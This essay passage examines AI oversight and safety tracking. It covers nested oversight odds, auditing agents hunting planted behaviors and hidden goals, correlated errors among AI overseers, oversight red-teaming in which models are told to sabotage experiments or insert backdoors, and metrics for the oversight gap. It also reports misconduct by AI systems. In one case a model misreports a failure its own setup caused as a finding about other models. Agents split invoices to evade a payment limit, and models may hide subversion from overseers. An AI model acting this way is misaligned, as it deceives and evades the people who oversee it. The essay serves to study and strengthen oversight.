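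A simplified version shows when such a chain helps. If the overseer's role is worth an advantage of *a* Elo points and the other model is *g* points stronger, the overseer's chance of success at one step is

1 / (1 + 10^((g − a)/400))

A chain works only if every step succeeds, so the steps' chances of success multiply. The table divides a total gap of 400 points into equal steps.

| Number of steps | No advantage for the overseer | Advantage of 400 points |
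|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In an even game, extra steps only add chances to fail. If the task favors the overseer, dividing the gap into steps helps up to a point, and here two steps work best. Results for the real games also depended heavily on the game. At a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further for even stronger overseen systems.

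The games are much simpler than supervising agents in a company, and the models are from 2025. Newer models could do better at every game without changing these rates much, because the rates depend on the gap between the two sides. The more useful lesson is probably that oversight works best when people design the task to favor the overseer. For example, the wholesaler could require agents to attach the invoice and the delivery note to every payment.

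AI does better at some other parts of the job. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted odd behaviors in models and had AI agents look for them. An agent that tried many different prompts found seven of ten planted behaviors. Another agent, asked to find a model's hidden goal, succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when a further agent combined the findings of many attempts. These results are useful for testing models before release, when a missed fault does less harm than it would later and searches are easy to repeat.

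More recent evidence from office work is mixed. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge ranked models well but passed far too many projects. All five models that reviewed CoworkerBench workdays approved of the days that included the unauthorized offer.

### When AI oversees AI

Many people in the field expect the human part of oversight to shrink. AI reads faster than people and doesn't lose focus after half an hour. *Work Agents* notes that tools such as Codex and Claude Code have already taken over some of the work of assessing results that people used to do.

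*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) presents a careful version of this view, in which machines do every check that can be mechanical, so that each change takes less work to govern as the number of changes rises. Agents propose changes, and accountable people have the final say on any that alter an earlier decision or an agreement between parts of the system. People can keep up because they deal with decisions, "which are rare," and not with changes, "which are many." If 10,000 changes a day require ten decisions, one person can consider each decision properly.

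The arrangement works only if a person or system recognizes when a change is really a decision. At the wholesaler, an agent that splits invoices has in effect decided to ignore the $5,000 limit, but each payment looks routine. If another AI system sorts the routine payments from the important ones, the finance manager sees only the payments it marks as important, so she needs some way to check its sorting.

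*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this problem for AI monitors in general. It argues that they face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. But requiring every checker to have its own checker would rule out human institutions too, since auditors have regulators but the chain of oversight eventually ends. It can end at an overseer that people have good reason to trust, for example because they have checked a random sample of its decisions themselves or planted fake invoices to see whether it objected.

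Shared errors are the more serious difficulty. Suppose agents make 200 faulty payments and an AI overseer catches 90% of them, leaving 20. A second overseer with the same catch rate and independent mistakes would leave two. Now suppose that half of the 200 faults come from a misunderstanding that the agents and both overseers share, perhaps about how to treat credit notes. Neither overseer would catch those 100. If each still caught 90% of the other faults it checked, 110 faults would remain after the first overseer and 101 after the second. Adding more overseers with the same misunderstanding would still leave at least 100.

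These numbers are invented, but models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the overseer from another developer may help less than one would expect. People share errors too, because they went to the same schools and read the same manuals. But their mistakes often differ from a model's, which is a reason to keep some people in the chain even when they are less accurate than the AI overseer.

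The human share of oversight will probably fall, but the total amount of human work may not. If AI took over 95% of code review while the volume of code grew 45-fold, people would still have 2.25 times as much to review as before. Their cases would also be harder, because the AI overseers would already have dealt with the obvious ones. This is Bainbridge's problem again, since people would have to handle the hard cases with less routine work to practice on.

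Some of the work of overseeing AI can't be handed to an AI system just by building a better overseer. An AI system could suspend a wholesaler's agents within a second of noticing a strange payment at three in the morning. But by nine, suppliers will be calling, and the finance manager will have to decide whether to switch the agents back on. She can't do that sensibly unless she understands why the system suspended them.

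## How the gaps mislead safety tracking

Before releasing a model, an AI developer faces a decision much like the finance manager's. It must judge whether the model could cause serious harm and whether the safeguards are good enough to let people use it. Safety tracking is the regular measurement that informs these decisions. It combines capability tracking, which measures how close models are to dangerous abilities, with tests of whether the safeguards keep pace.

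People outside AI companies use scores from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as a rough guide to how dangerous AI has become, because the scores are public and easy to understand, while much of the evidence that developers rely on is confidential. Neither benchmark was built for this purpose. Because of the work they leave out, their scores can overstate or understate the danger, and they don't measure whether anyone is keeping up with what AI systems do.

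### What the thresholds measure

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set the protections a model must have at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

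One danger that safety frameworks cover is that AI could speed up its own development so much that people don't have time to test one model properly before the next arrives. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, set the threshold at two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ if something other than researchers' time, such as computing power, limits progress. The company has since clarified the definition, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

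The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

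These thresholds are defined by how fast research goes, not by a benchmark score. That speed depends on everything researchers do, so someone has to infer from narrower evidence whether a model has passed them. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

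### When one step sets the pace

Suppose a model does very well on a benchmark of research tasks, and a reader concludes that AI research is about to speed up by a similar amount. The conclusion may be too strong, for the following reason:

1. Research needs every one of its steps, including choosing what to study and judging whether a result is real.
2. Benchmarks mostly test the steps that leave something to grade, and AI is better at those than at the rest.
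3. When every step is necessary, the step that AI does worst limits the whole.

The third premise comes from a model of production that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so one bad step ruins the good work in the others. Economists call such a step a weak link.

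Suppose a research project has four steps: choosing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. An AI agent does the last three at 99% of a good scientist's quality but chooses experiments only half as well. Its average quality is 87%, and a benchmark that leaves out the choice of experiment would show 99%. But the value of the research is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49% of what the scientist would have produced.

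The same thing happens with time. If each step takes a person ten hours, the whole project takes 40.

| How much faster AI makes the work | Hours per project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 1 |
| Three steps, 10 times faster | 13 | 3.1 |
| Three steps, 100 times faster | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| All four steps, 10 times faster | 4 | 10 |

If a person still spends ten hours of a forty-hour project choosing the experiment, the project can never go more than four times faster, however good the model gets at the other three steps. Making those steps a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster therefore adds little.

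The last row is the most worrying for safety tracking. Once AI can also choose experiments, the pace more than triples, from 3.1 to 10, but scores on the three tested steps don't change. Leaving that step out makes a benchmark exaggerate AI's effect on research today, and could later hide a sudden acceleration.

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because people can often rearrange work around a bottleneck. A team that chooses experiments badly might run fifty small ones instead of thinking hard about one. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, modeled how much research speeds up when coding gets faster. He stressed that METR colleagues disagree with the result. In the discussion that followed, a reader calculated that under a strict bottleneck, where half of the work isn't coding and more code can't replace any of it, even infinitely fast coding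 can at most double the output.

If other work were a strict bottleneck, Anthropic's engineers could not have made good use of their 45-fold increase in code. So AI must also have sped up the other work, or much of the new code must be for things that were not worth doing before. Another comment in the discussion describes the second possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

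### Misuse doesn't need a satisfied client

The Remote Labor Index counts a project as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the result. Someone who wants to cause harm has lower standards in most respects. A fraudster sending fake invoices doesn't need them to look elegant, doesn't care how the victim feels, needs no manager's approval, and will never have to justify the work to a regulator. Care, authority and accountability therefore limit what AI can do in a job but do very little to limit its use in fraud.

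A fraudster can tolerate far more failure than an employer could. A company would dismiss an assistant who got one task in twenty right. But if a fake invoice has a 5% chance of fooling each company that receives it, and the companies decide independently, a fraudster who sends it to 60 companies has a 95% chance of being paid at least once. A model can therefore become dangerous while its success rate is still too low for commercial use.

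The UK government's AI Security Institute recently measured one dangerous ability directly. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), says that the two models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 at $429, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

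The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones: the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is still strong evidence of the models' ability, and the institute considers it consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models.

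Economic-value scores did not reflect this jump. GPT-6 Astra even scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's variant of GDPval, so anyone who used that score to decide which model needed stronger safeguards would have chosen the wrong one. This is only one pair of models and one test, and GPT-5.6 Sol might also have broken into the network with more time or different prompts.

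The mistakes about authority that GPT-6.2 Astra made on CoworkerBench don't hold it back here either, because a hacker needs no sales manager's approval.

Some harms do depend on work the benchmarks omit. A con artist may have to maintain a relationship with a victim for months, and many physical crimes require manual skill. For these harms, high scores on document tasks would make AI look more dangerous than it is. A benchmark can therefore understate or overstate danger depending on the harm, and an average score over 44 occupations can't be adjusted for that.

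### Output can outgrow oversight

The safety of relying on AI agents depends partly on how much of their work a competent person checks and whether that person can stop them. An economic-value score rises when the agents' work improves, regardless of who checks it. Because oversight and work quality can change at different speeds, two companies could get the same score even if only one has overseers who still know what its agents are doing.

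Suppose a company's agents make 100 changes a week to its software, and its reviewers check 80 of them properly. Each year, the number of changes quadruples, while better tools let the reviewers double the number they check.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Checked | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Unchecked | 20 | 240 | 1,280 |

In two years, production grows 16-fold but the number of unchecked changes grows 64-fold. The number of faulty changes that nobody checked would still quadruple over the two years even if better models cut the share of faulty changes by three-quarters every year. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the models, the reviewers and the benchmark scores can all improve while the company becomes less safe.

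Safeguards need the same comparison. OpenAI reported that its new Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If each request that gets through could now do more than five times as much damage, the total risk from such requests has gone up. Nobody has a figure for that damage comparable to the refusal rates.

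Some direct evidence exists on how well AI does one part of oversight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, reports results on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes press coverage of the update. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models have improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, but AI testers can't yet rely on them to design new tests.

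Models can also miss faults that they could easily fix. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes having Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild W. H. Auden's famously difficult 1941 literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second included a childish game about ringing bells, and some of the model's readings of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had caught none of them itself. This is one person's experience with one project, and Mollick was very impressed by the model overall. A benchmark that graded only the final website would have credited the model with Mollick's corrections.

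### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on the AI-research threshold comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

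Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

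METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, a rough calculation, taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, puts AI's own contribution at a factor of about 1.7. That is below Anthropic's threshold of two, but the estimate is far too uncertain to show whether the company is above or below it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

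The lack of an obvious bottleneck counts against the O-ring argument, at least for now. If choosing good experiments were already holding Anthropic back, its models' improvement should have stopped accelerating. But METR measured that improvement mostly on tasks with clear answers, where slow progress in judgment might not reduce scores until much later, or at all.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and AI judges have been too generous before, as on the Remote Labor Index. That doesn't prove the estimate is too high, since rating who led a piece of work is a different task, but outsiders have no human ratings to compare it with.

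The 26% is also hard to convert into speed. If it is a share of working time, and the work Claude leads takes no time while everything else takes as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 1.35. METR's estimate is higher, so either AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, or "led" measures something other than time saved. The phrase "under human supervision" is also broad, covering both an engineer who follows every step and one who glances at the result.

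Surveying employees doesn't solve the problem. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and previous research had found that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but partly because of other evidence. It also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

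### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To find a model's 50% time horizon, researchers time skilled people on many tasks, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon should usually succeed at tasks that take a person one hour and usually fail at tasks that take 20 hours. The time horizon is an intuitive way to follow AI progress over the years, so it is tempting to apply it to work in general.

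The Center for AI Safety tried to measure time horizons on the Remote Labor Index, but the method didn't work. A time horizon makes sense only if a model fails more often as tasks get longer, and on the index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. Current models can't transcribe music or test a fast video game, which can be quick work for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center accepts that the assumption holds in some fields, such as coding, and that it might hold for freelance work when models improve. For now, a client can't infer from a 20-hour time horizon on programming tasks whether the same model can complete a 20-hour design project, or even a two-hour one.

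For safety tracking, the more important difference may be between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they point out that most tests of self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

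Their result covers only a few agents at one point in time, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. The evidence that the gap is growing is also weaker than the evidence that it exists, because showing growth would take repeated measurements of both kinds of task, and there are very few for open-ended tasks. METR's finding about test design is consistent with a gap, but the improvement over the past year suggests that the gap could also narrow. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

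### Can one infer the missing abilities?

AI abilities tend to rise together, so one might think these gaps matter little. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and writing reports. Success on CoworkerBench, for instance, closely follows Epoch AI's index of general capability, although that index contains no simulated coworkers. On that view, if a few scores predict the others this well, there is no need to measure every kind of work separately.

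This is a good argument for using benchmarks to rank models. It is less helpful for thresholds, which depend on a model's absolute ability. Suppose that four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on production, and 10, 15, 20 and 25 on a test of oversight. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the gap between them widens from 10 points to 55.

The oversight score here is always 5 plus a quarter of the production score, so someone who knew this formula could still calculate one from the other. But finding the formula requires testing oversight on at least two models, and it might not hold for later ones. The calibration of the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, for example, stopped working when newer models arrived.

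The general pattern also has exceptions. On CoworkerBench, general capability poorly predicted how well models kept confidences, and GPT-6 Astra improved at hacking while its score on one economic-value test did not improve. People who track safety by inferring the abilities that benchmarks leave out will usually be right. They are most likely to be wrong about new models that differ from earlier ones in unusual ways, which are the models for which safety tracking matters most.

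### Are dedicated danger tests enough?

Another reply is that economic-value benchmarks have nothing to do with safety, because developers and governments test for dangerous abilities directly. This is mostly right for hacking. The AI Security Institute can let a model try to break into a company's network, so nobody should infer that ability from GDPval, which tests work such as making spreadsheets.

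Research is different because it is economically valuable work. A test of whether AI can do it has to sample from the many things researchers do, specify each task and grade the result. Good judgment is hard to grade, even in a test meant to measure danger. The index behind METR's main estimate therefore has much the same gap as GDPval, since both favor tasks that come with clear instructions.

Dedicated tests can also stop being informative. Now that two models have compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, that test can show that the next model is more capable only if it succeeds with fewer resources. Such tests also measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it misbehaved, but not how many of its actions people check once a company is using it.

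The public also sees only part of the evidence gathered specifically to track safety. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave legislators, insurers and customers dependent on a summary or on whatever benchmarks they can see. OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI makes it easier to mistake those benchmarks for measures of danger.

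An episode from August shows how much can depend on who sees which figures. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. About three months after the report, and five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

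## Measurements that could fill the gaps

METR had to rely mostly on tasks with clear answers to judge how much AI speeds up research, because hardly anyone measures the rest of the work. Some alternatives to the existing benchmarks have begun to measure that work, while others are proposals that AI companies would have to carry out themselves.

### Choosing tasks on another basis

Wages don't show which duties workers would like help with. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over the O*NET duties of their own occupation. The researchers chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and wrote 130 tasks based on duties that workers wanted to delegate.

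Reporters, for example, most want AI to check source material. In GDPval's task for reporters, the AI edits a story using sources that somebody has already collected. In JobBench's task, it compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, confirms where pollution exceeded the limits and identifies the communities at greatest risk. JobBench therefore tests some of the verification that GDPval leaves to people.

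An AI judge grades each task against about 36 yes-or-no criteria. Judging a full run costs $1.50 to $2, compared with $38 to $46 for a stronger judge that gave nearly the same scores. The criteria form chains, and the AI being tested earns points only if it meets every criterion in a chain. With an independent 90% chance of meeting each of four criteria, it would complete the chain only 66% of the time, so scores are lower than they would be with partial credit. The best result in May 2026 was 45.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder half of the tasks, but stronger models have come out since.

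JobBench keeps some of the old filters. Li and colleagues ranked the eligible occupations by total wages and required every duty to be digital and gradable. They also had AI agents attempt each task repeatedly, and kept it only if the agents had collectively passed more than 90% of its rubrics. This filter shows that the criteria are achievable, but it also removes tasks far beyond today's AI, so JobBench can't show where AI fails completely.

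Workers' wishes about what to automate are also a doubtful guide to care and oversight. A nurse might want to hand over her paperwork but keep her conversations with patients, so a benchmark based on her wishes would contain only the paperwork. An engineer who finds reading logs tedious might want an AI to do it, even if the company needs a person to read them.

Another option is to keep the tasks and change the weights. A benchmark could use national statistics on time use, or on the value of household work, to give weight to activities outside the production boundary. The table applies the American figures that Folbre cites to a hypothetical AI that succeeds at 80% of paid tasks and 20% of unpaid ones.

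| Basis for the weights | Weight of unpaid work | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 0% | 80% |
| Household satellite account, 2019 | 22% | 67% |
| Time-use survey, 2023 | 48% | 51% |

Reweighting takes almost no extra work because the statistics already exist. But someone has to measure the 20% first, because reweighting can't make up for a kind of work that nobody has tested. Faults in the statistics, such as undercounted on-call hours, also carry over into the weights.

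SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, released GDPx in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate, two of GDPval's nine sectors. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. Two of the fields are alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

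The best score on GDPx was 12% at release. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. These low scores leave plenty of room to show overall progress, but each field has only about 19 tasks. A 19% success rate on 19 tasks has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so GDPx can't yet measure progress in alignment with any precision.

Safety filters sometimes block the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they consider both rankings defensible. The alternative ranking is a better guide to what the models could do without filters, but it leaves out alignment, the field closest to AI oversight. Even a perfect alignment score would show only that a model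 can do safety research, not whether people oversee the model.

Leaving out government makes sense for a firm that wants to know where expensive models will be worth their price, but it makes less sense for judging how AI affects the public. A town council may never buy the best model, and the mistakes of a cheaper one would still affect residents.

### Judging by an employer's standard

An employer can ask whether it would accept the AI's work from its own staff, without having to decide which tasks represent the economy. Epoch AI first tried this with one researcher's job, and the agents failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggested choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and checking repeatedly how well AI does them.

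In the larger Epoch Automation Reports, published in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would have. Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help.

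In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The criteria the models missed may be harder than the ones they met, so they may be less than 65% of the way there. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

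One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. If a model would otherwise have answered 60% of the questions correctly, losing 22% of its runs at random would cut its score to 47%. A reader who saw only the write-up would blame the tested model for the difference. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask why the runs had failed, and would probably need to have run similar experiments to think of asking.

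Hong's November update tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which also fell short of the standard.

Each round tests six models on 11 tasks, which produces 66 pieces of work to judge. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more effort than most benchmarks. A hospital or a law firm could run its own version, and its staff would know which parts of their jobs the test left out.

Epoch has already removed one task, making a simple chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models but makes the average a poor record of automation. If an employer dropped each task as soon as AI mastered it, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over one task after another. Such an employer should keep a public list of the tasks it has dropped.

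### Testing review itself

A high score on Epoch's tasks wouldn't show whether people would notice a faulty experiment in the AI's work. A tester could find out by planting errors in some of the work, giving it to reviewers, and recording how many errors they catch, how often they object to sound work, and how long they take. Airport security already uses a similar test, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

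Qazi and colleagues' experiment with physicians in Pakistan was a small planted-error test. The gap between the two groups averaged about 12 percentage points across six cases, but only three of them contained errors. If the cases were equally difficult and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the errors lowered physicians' scores by about 23 points on the other three. A complete test of how well physicians review suggestions would also have to count how often they rejected correct ones.

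False alarms matter because most work is sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain a fault, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults but also objects to 10% of the sound documents. She raises 135 objections, and 95 of them are mistaken. Her colleagues may stop taking them seriously. If half of the documents contained faults, eight out of nine of her objections would be correct. A test that plants faults in half of the documents would make her look much more useful than she is at work. It would probably also make her more alert, since she would expect to find faults.

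A separate test of reviewers takes far more expert time if errors are planted at a realistic rate. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so 100 errors is not too many. A test with 100 documents containing one error each and 100 sound documents would take about 363 hours of expert time, at the 109 minutes per review that GDPval's graders took. If only 5% of the documents contained an error, the test would need 2,000 documents to include 100 errors, and would take more than 3,600 hours.

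Companies can avoid most of this cost by planting errors in work that reviewers are already checking, as airports do. They must then be able to withdraw every error that a reviewer misses, or the wholesaler may pay the fake invoices it planted.

A test of error checking should measure people and AI both separately and together, because nobody can calculate the joint result from the separate ones. A person who catches 80% of errors and an AI system that catches 70% would together catch 94% if their mistakes were independent. But if the person simply accepts the AI's verdicts, the two catch only 70%, which is less than the person would catch alone.

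Planted errors normally imitate honest mistakes, but an AI system might also hide something deliberately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this called oversight red-teaming. An AI company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors into the company's software or manipulate test results, and then measure the percentage of these actions that its oversight systems catch. The company would need an isolated copy of its research environment so that the sabotage did no damage, and Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate. The result wouldn't show how often a model would try any of this without instructions.

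*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the proposal focuses on automated monitoring rather than on whether the people involved understand the research. A company with excellent monitoring software could do very well under the proposal even if its staff couldn't explain what the software had caught.

### Counting the faults that get through

A good detection rate protects a company only if reviewers check enough of the work. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 outputs a day, of which 5% are faulty. Reviewers check 240 outputs, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the faults in them, so about 40 faulty outputs a day get through. The company then triples the agents' output but keeps the same reviewers. If they still check 240 outputs a day, and the fault and detection rates don't change, about 140 faulty outputs a day get through.

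| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty outputs | 50 | 150 |
| Outputs checked | 240 | 240 |
| Faulty outputs among those checked | 12 | 12 |
| Faults caught | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Faults that slip through | about 40 | about 140 |

The agents succeed 95% of the time in both columns, so a benchmark would show no change. Reviewers find about ten faults a day before and after, so their records wouldn't alert a manager either.

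If *N* is the number of outputs, *f* the share that are faulty, *c* the number checked and *d* the detection rate, the number of faults that slip through is

f(N − cd)

At 3,000 outputs a day, even perfect reviewers would let 138 faults through, because they would never see most of the work. To get back to 40 missed faults, the company would have to check about 2,740 outputs a day instead of 240, or cut the fault rate from 5% to 1.4%. If it could instead pick 240 outputs that were three times as likely as average to be faulty, missed faults would fall from 140 to 121.

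A company can also use the formula to decide what to measure first. In the "before" column, if reviewers caught 60% of faults instead of 80%, 43 faults would get through instead of 40. If they checked all 1,000 outputs, the same drop in detection would double the number that get through, from 10 to 20. A company that checks a quarter of its agents' work should therefore start by counting how much it checks, which takes little effort, and leave the planted-error test until it checks more.

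A company can't observe its fault rate directly, so it will eventually need the planted-error test, which measures the share of planted errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers find faults in 4% of what they check and catch 80% of the planted errors, the company can divide 4% by 0.8 to estimate a true rate of 5%. That estimate will be too low if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones. A single count of faults also gives a misspelled name the same weight as a leaked password.

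### Measuring inside developers

Only the companies that run the agents have the numbers for this calculation. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that AI developers could track as they automate their own research. They mainly want to track the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish this from oversight capacity, because a company may have skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools but decide that using them takes too long.

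The table shows six of the metrics, each with one way it could mislead.

| Metric | What the company records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Approvals can become automatic clicks |
| Researcher time allocation | Hours that staff spend on each activity, including oversight | Long hours don't show that anyone caught anything |
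| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey answers after decisions such as whether to release a model | Staff may not notice how much the AI's advice shaped their choice |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Share of AI outputs that had defects, by level of review | Defects that nobody has found don't count |
| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | Better detection makes the number go up |
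| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Dearer chips raise it without any automation |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with permission lists, time allocation and the survey on high-stakes decisions. They expect the retrospectives to take the most effort, because a company has to label its AI-generated work, record how closely people reviewed it and track defects that appear later.

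The retrospectives can also make careful review look harmful if managers send the riskiest changes to the most careful reviewers. For example, 6% of the closely reviewed changes might turn out to have defects, compared with 2% of the rest, even though close review probably prevented an even higher rate. Sending a small random sample of changes for close review would give a fair comparison.

Some of the 14 metrics track whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes models more capable. If AI made capabilities teams three times as fast and safety teams one and a half times as fast, both would report that AI was helping. But in a year, the capabilities teams would do work that used to take three years, while the safety teams would do work that used to take 18 months. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up, because safety is harder to measure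 and AI systems may hide their misbehavior.

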